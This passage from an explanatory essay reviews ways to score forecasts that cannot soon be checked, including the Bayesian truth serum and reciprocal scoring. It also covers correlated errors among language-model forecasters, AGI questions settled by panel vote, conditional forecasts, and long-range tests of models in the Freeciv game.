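where *x<sub>k</sub>* is the share of people who chose the answer and *y<sub>k</sub>* is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. Suppose 40% of respondents endorse a statement, but everyone had expected 25%. Endorsing it scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. Rejecting it scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, even though most people rejected it. The full method also scores the predictions, so that respondents have a reason to take them seriously.

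The method works if people treat their own answer as a clue to what others will say. Weaver and Prelec use the example of asking people whether they have ever exaggerated a tax deduction. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that the share who have is either 60% or 20%, with equal probability. A person who has exaggerated is herself a small piece of evidence for 60%, so she expects 50% on average. A person who hasn't expects 33%. Each therefore thinks that the group as a whole will underestimate people like them, and that their own honest answer will turn out surprisingly common. Their expected scores are:

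| | Answering "yes" | Answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has exaggerated | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Has not exaggerated | −0.28 | 0.05 |

In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec showed 133 people 72 names and terms, 24 of them invented, and asked which they recognised. Paying people according to their Bayesian truth serum scores reduced the number of invented items they claimed to know, with little effect on the real ones. This held even when the researchers also paid 10 cents for every item people said they recognised.

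The theory assumes that people share the same starting beliefs, update them correctly and are so many that no single answer changes the result. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets these conditions, so they ran experiments. Honest answering is also just one of several stable outcomes. If everyone agreed to answer "no" and predict 100% "no", no one person could gain by answering differently.

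A larger problem for forecasting is that the score rewards people for saying what they believe, even if it is false. People who are wrong about the next century have no reason to answer differently, and their scores won't reveal the mistake.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring applies a simpler version of the idea to forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is. If the other group is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right forecast.

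The weakness of rewarding agreement is that forecasters can win with any shared answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who receive a prize only if they all give the same number. They would receive the same prize whether they all researched the question and said 500 million, all did a quick search and said 100 million, or all said zero. The researchers solve this by assuming that at least one participant always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer.

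A forecaster may also leave out something she knows if she thinks the other group doesn't know it. Large groups reduce this temptation. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. Friends in opposite groups could still agree on their answers in advance, so the organiser has to keep group membership secret.

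To test whether the method reduces accuracy, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten short-run questions on subjects such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third group prizes drawn at random. On the main measure, the first two groups did about equally well and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the first group did slightly better than the second.

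This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing to predict real outcomes, so the people predicting their answers had a target tied to the facts. On a question about the next century, the outcome would come too late to score either group, and each could only try to match the other's answers.

The researchers' second study was closer to that situation. In August 2020, they asked two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the number. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the true figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had already died by the end of September. Two independent teams of proven forecasters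 could therefore agree and still be far off, although their ranking of policies may still have been sound, since it depends on differences between forecasts.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless propose reciprocal scoring for distant catastrophes, where forecasts would otherwise often go unscored.

### When the peers are language models

An organiser could replace the two teams with language models, which are cheap to run and have no friendships with members of the other team. But two copies of one model would predict each other's answers almost perfectly, whether or not those answers were right. Models from different companies may be similar enough to cause the same problem, because they are trained on much of the same text.

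*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while the paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for related questions, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation comes from chance rather than from shared flaws in the models. If three perfect forecasters all give an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, they all have the same error.

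Language models make the same mistakes on exams more often than chance can explain. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more when they were wrong. This weakens one of the safeguards in reciprocal scoring, choosing the models with the best records, because those models may also share the most mistakes.

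The truth serum has a similar problem. If every model gives the same answer and predicts that the others will too, they all score ln(1) = 0, whether or not the answer is correct. A model's answer is also weaker evidence than a person's about what a human population thinks, because the model is not a sample from that population.

Researchers are trying these methods on models anyway. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model by how much its answers help an expert predict what other participants will report, and claims that this resists deception. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum to train models not to flatter their users. For forecasting, a tester should at least include some questions that will soon be settled, without telling the models which ones. The tester should then check whether the models that score well against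 their peers also score well against actual outcomes.

### Settling a question about AI by indicator or by vote

Forecasts about AI show what a tester can do when a question is distant and its terms are disputed. People disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Two forecasters who expect the same machines in 2035 could therefore give different answers.

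One solution is to let a panel decide. In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined general AI as having arrived when most of its panellists agree that it has. This gives the question a clear way to settle, but forecasters are now predicting the panel's vote. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that such a system will exist by a certain year. If it does, she expects a 70% chance that most panellists will have agreed by then that it exists, and if it doesn't, a 5% chance that they will have agreed too early. Her forecast of the vote should be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 64%. Someone who takes this as her probability that the system will exist will think her much more doubtful than she is.

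The vote also depends on who is on the panel. Members may leave, and those who remain may raise their standards as machines improve. An organiser can limit this by fixing the definition, the voters and the voting dates in advance, and by having the panel vote on some current systems first. If panellists already disagree about those, anyone forecasting their future vote will mostly be predicting how they will disagree.

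The same survey had a question on task length, but events tested those forecasts within weeks. Task length can be measured without a vote on whether the model is intelligent, by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and then finding the task length at which the model fails half the time. But a good forecast of task length isn't necessarily a good forecast of general AI, because a model could complete long programming tasks and still be unable to do many other jobs.

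The value of a short-run indicator depends on how closely it is linked to the long-run question. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI by 2035 a 20% chance. She thinks some milestone has an 80% chance of coming by 2028 if general AI will arrive by 2035, and a 30% chance if it won't. Her forecast for the milestone should then be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%. If the milestone comes, her forecast for general AI should rise to 40%, and if not, it should fall to about 7%. In 2028, a tester can score her forecast for the milestone and check that she changes her forecast for general AI by the right amount. Nobody can yet score the 80% and the 30%, though the size of that change depends mostly on them.

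Forecasts about AI have had a poor record even on questions that have been settled. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. Astral Codex Ten's essay on AI forecasting counts this among their failures. One such miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying.

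The essay suggests that the usual method of starting from past rates and adjusting slightly may be wrong for forecasting AI, and that reasoning from a general principle, such as the steady gains from larger models, may work better. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told its author that a model can't fix this by answering as if progress will be fast, because it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

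### Conditional forecasts and causes

Many people who ask for a forecast want to know what would happen if they acted. According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts consulted for the essay thought AI was gradually improving but still behind the best human forecasters. They wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person, and were preparing a better test.

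Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the question a decision-maker has in mind. Karger and colleagues give the example of a mask mandate, which governments are more likely to impose when an epidemic is bad. Suppose a severe year and a mild year are equally likely:

| | Severe year | Mild year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 90,000 |
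| Chance of a mandate | 80% | 20% |

The mask mandate cuts deaths by 10% whether or not the year is severe. But if there is a mandate, the year is probably severe, so the correct forecast is 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 306,000 deaths. Without a mandate, the correct forecast is 160,000. Someone who compared the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that the mandate nearly doubles the number of deaths.

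Karger and colleagues therefore asked their teams to assume that a policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. Under that wording, the forecasts are 225,000 deaths with a mandate and 250,000 without, which gives the right effect. However, nobody can settle the question, because only one of the two situations will occur.

An AI forecaster could also break a question into many branches, each a combination of factors such as an election result, the state of the economy and whether there is a war. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 branches, far too many for a team of people but manageable for a machine. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company does something similar, and that nobody has studied how well it works.

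FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* limits its causal forecasts to cases with a sole decision-maker, full context, and a decision that will come soon and be hard to reverse. Full context would help in the mask example, because a forecaster who already knows the epidemic is severe learns nothing more about it from the mandate. But this is a company's account of its own product, and it can't be checked against outcomes the way an election forecast can.

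The Forecasting Research Institute uses a game to score forecasts of what would happen if something were changed, since the real world can't be rerun. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) has models forecast the course of Freeciv, a free strategy game in which computer players build rival civilisations. The researchers can copy a saved game, change one thing, play on and score the forecast for the changed game. In their first trials, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold.

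The results so far are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was reacting to the change and not to the conditional wording. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better, so the result doesn't show that the model reacted well. The researchers describe these trials as demonstrations, too small to test how well models handle interventions.

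### Long-range forecasts when growth breaks

The game also lets researchers test long-range forecasts in minutes. In the study by Lee and colleagues, models read a report on turn 60 and forecast up to turn 270. Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for those 210 turns ahead, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But all the questions come from 11 games, so a few surprising wars could account for much of the difference.

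Yes-or-no questions can also hide the worst errors. Suppose a model is asked for the number of disease cases that it thinks has a 10% chance of being exceeded, which forecasters call the 90th percentile. If the outcome is below that number, the usual penalty is a tenth of the difference. With an outcome of 100 cases, a model that answered 1,000 loses 90 points and one that answered 10,000 loses 990. If the question had been whether cases would exceed 500, neither model could have had a squared error above 1.

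Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that this difference can reverse the ranking of models. They asked for five percentiles instead of a single probability and compared the scores with a general index of each model's ability. In the game, more capable models forecast better 30 turns ahead (correlation 0.67) but worse 210 turns ahead (correlation −0.42, with a wide uncertainty range of −0.72 to −0.02). On yes-or-no questions, the more capable models still did better.

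The more capable models seem to have detected fast growth and extrapolated it too far. The correlation between ability and forecast quality was −0.62 on artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until the authorities intervened, but +0.61 on series that grew linearly before a similar fall. A sudden fall was therefore not enough to cause the problem.

The pattern also appeared in real data. For 1,339 measles seasons in the United States between 1928 and 1962, more capable models made better forecasts than weaker ones two weeks ahead but worse forecasts 20 weeks ahead. This is stronger evidence than the paper's results on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, because the researchers chose those three cases knowing that the growth had ended. The reversal did not appear for influenza, which grew less explosively.

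Knowing what the data described didn't always help models forecast. Naming the country and start date reversed the effect for COVID-19, but identifying the data made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the inflation, but still followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

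Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI, expecting too little growth. A model that extended the curve would have scored well on AI progress in recent years and very badly on a measles season after its peak. The model's record so far can't show whether AI progress will continue along the curve or turn away from it.

None of these tests covers forecasts decades ahead. Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but it covers only human forecasters. The ideal experiment, according to the essay, would ask an AI system with no knowledge of modern events to forecast them. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1950 could forecast the following 50 years without any risk of remembering them. But it would have much less training data than current models, so it might make quite different mistakes.
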